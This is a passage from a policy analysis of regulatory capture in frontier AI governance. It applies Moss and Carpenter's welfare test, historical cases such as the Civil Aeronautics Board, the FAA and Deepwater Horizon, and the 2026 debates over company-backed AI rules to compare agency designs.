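One interviewee had attended dinners that pushed the limits on gifts to officials as far as possible. Another pointed out that an invitation to speak at an event can raise an official's standing without counting as a gift under ethics rules. Companies also pay for some technical posts in government. A current or former congressional staffer said that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the strictest kinds of regulation less likely. This may reflect industry influence or a better understanding among staff of which rules would work.

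Companies also exerted influence through the choice of subject. One of the two congressional interviewees said that companies prefer to argue over technical details because they have more data than anyone else and can produce more when needed. An official who accepts that framing may never get to the political question of who should bear the risk. Citation counts would not show this influence, and neither would a comparison of drafts if the official had dropped the question before writing one.

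One researcher thought the biggest channel of influence by far was the appearance of consensus within the industry, because governments often defer to it. Two European interviewees added that large companies may have more control over what trade associations decide. Researchers can test this by checking whether an association's letters to Congress follow its largest members' positions even when smaller members have publicly disagreed. If they do, the consensus is partly an illusion, and researchers could then ask congressional staff whether they knew about the disagreement.

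Interviews about a single decision would produce better evidence than another general ranking of channels. Trump's rejection of the first executive order on frontier models in May 2026 would be a good subject. A researcher could speak separately to the officials who drafted the order, the advisers who objected and the companies affected, and ask each of them to say who had wanted the review window shortened before suggesting any answers. The researcher should also ask for a date, a message or another person who was present to support each claim. A claim confirmed by two people with opposing interests is stronger evidence than 15 experts naming the same channel.

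## A captured agency or no agency: what the evidence changes

Critics of AI regulation often warn that companies would capture any agency Congress created, while supporters answer that companies already influence policy without one. Both may be right, so it is more useful to compare a flawed agency with a flawed alternative. Carpenter and Moss's distinction between weak and strong capture helps make that comparison. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency.

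Proof of strong capture therefore does not always support deregulation. If companies have captured a regulator by weakening it, Carpenter and Moss think replacing it may make more sense than removing the remaining rules.

### The welfare test

In a footnote to the book's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter reduce the test to four quantities:

- B is the benefit of the regulation.
- K is its cost.
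- C is what capture takes away, as lost benefits or added costs.
- η is the cutoff, the net benefit a regulation needs to be preferable to something else.

Capture is strong if

B − K − C < η

With a cutoff of zero, an agency with benefits of 10 and costs of 3 can lose up to 7 to capture before the public would be better off without it.

Capture is strong when it makes an agency's costs exceed its benefits, regardless of how often the agency favours the industry. An agency could favour the industry in nearly every decision and still be only weakly captured, if the rest of its work was valuable enough. If an agency's benefits had barely exceeded its costs, a single concession could make it strongly captured even though it resisted the industry on most matters.

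The equation has no separate term for what companies do outside the agency, which is most of what the evidence on AI describes. Two further quantities, which are not part of Moss and Carpenter's test, can fill the gap:

- N is the public's loss from informal influence when there is no agency.
- M is the loss from informal influence elsewhere in government when there is one.

With a cutoff of zero, the public's position is −N without an agency and B − K − C − M with one. The agency is better when

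C < B − K + N − M

The table applies this to two invented cases, both with B = 10 and K = 3.

| C | N | M | Agency, ignoring informal influence | Agency, counting it | No agency | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 3 | −2 | −5 | −6 | Agency |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | +2 | −7 | −6 | No agency |

The agency that loses 9 to capture is the better choice, even though it fails Moss and Carpenter's test, because it halves the damage from informal influence. The agency that loses only 5 passes the test, but damage elsewhere rises from 6 to 9 because companies have much more to fight over.

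Researchers can easily count the same loss twice. If a company persuades the president to make the agency drop a test, the loss belongs in C or in M, but not in both. The sum should include N and M only if B is the agency's benefit compared with an imaginary world free of informal influence. If a researcher instead compared a regulated industry with a real unregulated one, B would already include N − M. In the table's first case, B would then be 13 (10 + 6 − 3), and B − K − C would give the agency a lead of 1, as in the table. Adding N − M again would wrongly raise the lead to 4.

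Nobody has credible values for these quantities in frontier AI. The widest disagreement is probably about B, the benefit of an uncaptured agency, and evidence about lobbying can't settle it. Suppose capture destroys 60% of an agency's benefits and the agency costs 3. The public then gains 1 if B is 10 and 37 if B is 100. Someone who expects unsupervised models to cause a catastrophe can therefore accept much more capture than someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

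### How a captured agency could be worse than none

Weakening an agency can take away, at most, the benefits it would have brought (B). If companies destroyed all of B, the public would have wasted K, but that would not be a disaster. A captured AI agency would have to do some further harm to leave people much worse off than they would be with no agency.

A captured agency could keep competitors out, which was Stigler's main concern. It could displace other protections, for example if its approval overrode state laws or helped a company defend itself in court, though the bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. It could also falsely reassure the public. In an 1892 letter, Olney predicted that the railroad commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and would protect the railroads from harsher laws.

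A weak rule might even make products less safe. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models two companies that share the revenue from an AI product. One builds a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each decides how much to spend on safety. If the law sets a safety minimum only for the company that adapts the model, the company that builds it can spend less on safety, because it knows the other will have to make up the difference.

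Suppose that, without any rule, the developer would take safety to 4 and its customer would raise it to 10. Under a legal minimum of 9, the developer might stop at 2. The customer, with more left to add, would then do just enough to reach 9. In the model, the rule backfires like this only when the minimum is no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway, and never when the rule applies to the developer alone.

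Laufer and colleagues do not model lobbying, and their result shows only that backfiring is possible. But companies lobby over who should have the duties, as OpenAI did over the EU's AI Act. If lobbying moved duties from developers to their customers and kept those duties weak, B could be negative even with honest and competent inspectors.

### Why evidence of influence supports both sides

The evidence on AI lobbying, donations and private meetings in Washington comes from a field without a regulator, so it mostly concerns N and makes the present arrangement look worse. But the companies would keep their money, staff and contacts if Congress created an agency, so the same evidence also predicts a higher C and M. People can therefore fairly cite Meta's lobbying budget as a reason for or against creating an agency.

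We do not know how much industry influence an agency would displace, expose or attract. It would displace influence if private dinners no longer affected decisions and companies had to make their case in written comments. It would expose influence if companies lobbied just as hard but left a record that rivals, reporters and courts could use. It would attract influence if companies began to lobby over things that had not existed before, such as the agency's budget, its choice of director and its definition of a frontier model.

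Some evidence suggests that agencies attract influence and expose it. The federal energy regulator's consultations attracted data centre companies, and published comments on agency rules let researchers detect the effect of company grants to charities. Evidence that agencies displace informal influence is much harder to find, because it would consist of private meetings that no longer took place.

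The comparison is also biased because an agency's scandals are more likely to become public. An agency writes inspection reports, journalists can request its emails, and its officials testify under oath. Decisions made over dinner at the White House leave much less evidence. Counting known scandals would therefore make regulated industries appear to have more influence over government than unregulated ones, even if the opposite were true.

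Engstrom, in *Corralling Capture*, argues that anyone worried about captured agencies should ask what the alternative is. If Congress writes more detailed laws, companies can lobby the committees that draft them. If it leaves matters to the courts, companies that litigate repeatedly have more resources than people who sue once, and can choose which cases to fight in order to shape the law. Borrowing a phrase from the legal scholar Neil Komesar, Engstrom says legislatures, agencies and courts tend to "move together". If that is right, N is usually high wherever C is high, and severe capture is weaker evidence for abolishing an agency than it seems.

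Engstrom also thinks capture is a greater danger in single cases than in general rules. An agency has to explain a rule it writes, but it may never have to explain why it didn't prosecute a company. An AI agency that approved models one at a time would mostly decide single cases, so its C might be higher than studies of rulemaking suggest. But the White House has also been restricting models one at a time since June, with even less explanation.

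### The case against a new agency

The best argument in Stigler's tradition is that a company has a great deal at stake in the rules for its own industry, while each voter has very little. Companies will therefore supply most of the information, draft language and legal challenges, no matter who runs the agency and even if no official is corrupt.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this to AI. Regulators will know less than companies about how models behave and how people use them, so they will have to ask the companies. Large developers can then recommend their own practices as the standard, which smaller rivals with different systems will struggle to meet. Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, such as negligence, fraud and contract law, which would still apply without an agency and which judges can apply to new technology case by case.

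Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy act. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights. Legislators hurriedly passed their own law to head it off, using some language from lobbyists. The state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs. When a new agency took over enforcement, large technology companies commented on its draft rules, paid for white papers and hired former officials.

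*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Dickinson cites it for three reasons why capture is a risk: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Metcalf also describes the injustices that captured safety rules could cause and criticises several proposals for preventing them. His warning matters because safety rules are popular, and voters who support a rule's purpose may not look closely at who benefits from its details.

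But Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. This covers a developer that obtains a licensing rule to exclude rivals, but not obviously one that enriches itself by preventing a rule. An analysis that uses this definition will therefore count losses in C and overlook many of those in N.

A similar objection applies to Dickinson's conclusion that the real choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be". That conclusion treats the status quo as if Google had no influence over it. By his own account, the privacy act also gave users meaningful new rights and encouraged other places to consider similar laws. If those gains outweighed the drawbacks, California is a case of weak capture, which is an argument for drafting such laws more carefully.

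### The dispute over company-backed rules

Accusations of capture are sharpest when AI companies themselves ask for rules. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also wanted a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this waiting period a "speed limit" and notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

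Sacks had been making the case since September. He asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He wanted product liability to discipline the companies instead of a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had prompted new calls for reform (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

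The think tank R Street makes a less conspiratorial version of the charge. It casts AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in an old theory of regulation, in which Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them because they profited from them. On this view, safety advocates can be sincere and still help large developers obtain rules that suit them.

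A fixed cost, such as an annual audit, takes a larger share of a small developer's income than of Anthropic's, so even well-meant rules can protect large companies. This effect does not show why Anthropic supports such rules. Carpenter and Moss quote a character in a P. D. James novel who says that "every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive". Sacks has also had a financial interest in AI companies, and we can't infer more from his motives than from Amodei's.

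Accusations of capture can also serve an industry. The LessWrong forum post *reverse regulatory capture* applies its title to companies that complain of capture to defeat a regulation they dislike. An official who warns about capture may be protecting the public from large companies or helping those companies avoid oversight. The warning sounds the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence of what the proposed rule would do.

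A reasonable answer to Sacks's question about permission is that a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals, so it may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. Laufer and colleagues model a developer and its customer, and prove that safety rules of the right strength can leave both companies better off, because each can invest in safety without fearing that the other will take advantage. The model does not cover competing developers, but the logic is similar. A company's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule harms the public.

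The details of a rule are more informative. A waiting period that applies only to models able to help build their successors would mainly burden the leading developers, while a licence required of every developer would burden small ones most. Even a rule that burdens only the leaders could benefit them by slowing the rival just behind. Anthropic's support for tighter limits on chip sales to China fits both its stated concern about safety and its commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors.

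Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This seems the right use of the evidence, since company support for a bill is a good reason to examine who drafted it and who would pay for it, but not to conclude that there should be no bill.

### The case for an agency

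Moss and Carpenter argue that weak capture affects most agencies, perhaps all, and that strong capture is rare. Their contributors found industry influence at agencies from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, but also found limits on it. One contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, compared three public health agencies with the federal firearms bureau, which had been much less independent of gun dealers. The health agencies had built up their own scientific expertise, which gave them legitimacy and some freedom from the companies they regulated. If agencies differ this much, design can probably reduce C.

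Carpenter and Moss also object to studies that treat regulation as either good or captured. In 2002 Simeon Djankov and colleagues compared countries' rules for starting a business and found that strict rules brought no visible benefit to the public. Djankov and his colleagues at the World Bank then set up a programme that promoted deregulation around the world. Carpenter and Moss argue that this reasoning omits everything between the two extremes, including rules that are partly captured but still worth having.

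Their claim that strong capture is rare is less well supported. They set a very high standard of proof and find that hardly any case meets it. Failure to meet that standard is a good reason to reject a particular accusation, but we can learn little from it about how many unproven accusations are true. Also, most of their evidence comes from established American agencies, while an AI agency would be new, short of experts and dependent on a handful of companies.

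AI company leaders and others who want binding oversight can make a narrower argument that holds even if strong capture is common. Companies already influence the voluntary commitments, unpublished test rules and case-by-case restrictions that govern frontier models. If an agency had a legal mandate, critics could at least compare its decisions with that mandate and challenge them in court. The argument depends on M. If the agency approved models on paper while the president's advisers made the real decisions, the public would have the drawbacks of both a formal agency and informal influence.

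### Airlines, offshore oil and derivatives

The Civil Aeronautics Board is the nearest thing to a proven case of capture. From 1938 it decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. In 1975 Donald Baker, a Justice Department antitrust official, told a Senate hearing that regulatory agencies had generally used their wide discretion in favour of the companies they regulated, and that the board was no exception (quoted in Carpenter and Moss).

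The case for closing the board did not depend on proof that the airlines had captured it. On busy routes within California and within Texas, which the board did not control, fares were often about half those on interstate routes of similar length. If a rule raises prices and brings little in return, B is smaller than K even when C is zero. Congress began to remove the board's powers in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

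Congress kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates safety and has also been close to the airlines. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) describes how the FAA has, since 1975, let airlines and their staff report safety problems in return for a waiver of penalties. In 2001 it also promised not to release the reports. This arrangement, which a cynic would call capture, produced roughly 900,000 reports, with information that government auditors said was not available any other way. Fatal accidents fell dramatically after the 1960s, though Reiss does not claim that the reports caused this.

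The same closeness did harm at Southwest Airlines. An FAA inspector apparently warned of fatigue cracks in its aircraft as early as 2003, but the agency did nothing because the official in charge was too friendly with Southwest's management. FAA staff also told the airline about inspections in advance. Reiss concludes that researchers should ask when a close relationship helps and when it hurts, compared with realistic alternatives.

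The board and the FAA suggest that an AI agency's powers would matter as much as its independence. An agency that decided how many companies could train frontier models would resemble the board, and its capture could add large costs. An agency that tested models and collected reports of failures would be closer to the FAA, where the main danger is that inspectors ignore problems.

The Minerals Management Service supervised offshore drilling and collected the government's royalties from it. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing eleven workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil, according to *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a blog post that calls the service a textbook case of capture. Reiss notes that the Interior Department's inspector general had already found a "culture of ethical failure" there, with staff accepting meals, drinks and lodging from oil companies.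 But those findings concerned a programme that took royalties in the form of oil and gas and sold them, so they do not by themselves explain a failure of drilling safety.

Christopher Carrigan's study, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that companies did influence the service, but that voters and legislators also pushed it in the industry's favour and gave it aims that were hard to reconcile. An agency that raises more revenue when companies drill more has a reason to regulate them lightly, even if they give its staff no gifts. Some of what looked like capture therefore came from the way Congress designed the service.

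After the spill, the Obama administration abolished the service and divided its work among three new bodies. Carpenter and Moss recommend this kind of replacement when corrosive capture is strong. Leaving offshore drilling unregulated would have been hard to justify, because the same companies would have made the same decisions with no inspector at all. The case is also a warning against relying on liability alone, as Sacks proposes for AI. BP eventually paid tens of billions of dollars for the spill, but the risk of such a bill had not prevented it.

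Over-the-counter derivatives, financial contracts that banks trade privately rather than on an exchange, are an example of government deciding against regulation. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, publicly asked whether these contracts needed more oversight. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the main securities regulator opposed her, and Congress temporarily barred the commission from acting. In 2000 Congress passed a law that put most of the contracts beyond the reach of federal regulators and state gambling laws.

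The face value of outstanding contracts grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to more than $670 trillion in mid-2008. That year the insurer AIG needed a government rescue, largely because it could not afford to honour the protection it had sold on mortgage investments. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, called the 2000 law a key turning point on the way to the crisis. Four of the commission's ten members did not endorse its report.

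The derivatives case shows that N can be very large, but it doesn't show that lobbying was the only reason. Financial companies wanted the exemption, and Carpenter and Moss count using jurisdictional limits to keep out an aggressive agency as a form of corrosive capture. But officials such as Alan Greenspan also believed that banks would police one another. Agencies with power over the banks and AIG failed to see the danger, so a stronger commission might have missed it too.

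The derivatives market is also an imperfect test of having no regulator, because Congress prevented regulation, including by the states. The closest parallel in AI is the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025. A country with no AI agency but with active states and courts would have more protection than the derivatives market had.

### Designs between the extremes

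Congress has options besides one powerful agency and no agency. The table gives the likely direction of each design's effects. These are predictions from the arguments and cases above, since nobody has measured the effects for frontier AI.

| Design | Capture losses (C) | Informal influence elsewhere (M) | What outsiders could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of frontier models | Low, because officials decide little | Little change | Who is building what, and when |
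| Auditors whom the company chooses and pays | May move from the agency to the auditors | Little change | Very little, unless they publish their findings |
| Auditors whom the agency assigns at random | Lower | Some lobbying over who may be an auditor | Whether some auditors are more lenient |
| Authority divided among several agencies | Lower or higher, depending on the cause of capture | Higher if the White House settles their disputes | Differences in how agencies treat the same model |
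| Published drafts, comments and reasons, with court review | Lower for rules than for single cases | Some moves into the open | Requests, changes and explanations |
| Contact logs for the agency only | Slightly lower | Higher if companies go to the White House instead | Access to the agency |
| Contact logs for the agency, White House and Congress | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | Access across government |

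In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that government should build the means of making and enforcing rules before settling all their content. One of her examples is a register of frontier models. A register gives officials few decisions that industry could influence, so C should be small. B would also be small if the register were the only measure, but the government would know which models exist.

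Hadfield also proposes regulatory markets, in which developers buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. This could bring in expertise that a public agency cannot afford. But developers may prefer a lenient regulator, just as banks, in Carpenter and Moss's account, choose the legal form that gives them the least rigorous one. The White House accord has the same problem in a simpler form, because each company hires its own auditors.

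Randomly assigning auditors would stop a company from rewarding a lenient auditor with repeat business. It would also let researchers compare auditors who had handled similar cases, as they did with patent examiners. But it would not prevent auditors from favouring the whole industry, and because there are only a few frontier developers, the auditors would soon know them all.

Economists disagree about whether to divide authority among several regulators. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that separate regulators each hold only part of the information, which makes a corrupt deal with the industry harder to arrange. Moss and Carpenter point out that this helps only if collusion is the problem. If the problem is a lack of expertise, as in McCarty's model, splitting a small group of experts among several agencies would leave each agency more dependent on the companies. Lack of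 expertise seems the more pressing problem for AI, so one well-staffed testing centre is probably better than three weak ones. It still makes sense to separate conflicting duties, as the government did after Deepwater Horizon, so the agency that tests models should not also promote American AI exports.

Review by the White House's regulatory office is another check that may work differently for an AI agency. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz consider that office hard to capture because it deals with every industry, and they want it to examine agencies' failures to act as well as their rules. That would document inaction, which often goes unrecorded under corrosive capture. But the president's advisers are already the main route for informal influence over frontier AI, so White House review of an AI agency's decisions could give companies a second chance to weaken them.

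Contact logs would reduce influence only modestly, since they record meetings without preventing them. If the agency had to log its meetings and the White House did not, a company could take its awkward requests to the White House. Logs can also discourage useful candour. The FAA received its safety reports partly because it promised to keep them confidential, so a sensible law might require publication of the date, participants and subject of a meeting but keep technical reports of failures confidential.

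Congress could require these logs before it creates any agency, although a president might challenge the part that covers the White House. Researchers would then have a record of access from before the agency opened, and could check whether private contacts with the White House fell afterwards or continued alongside contacts with the agency.
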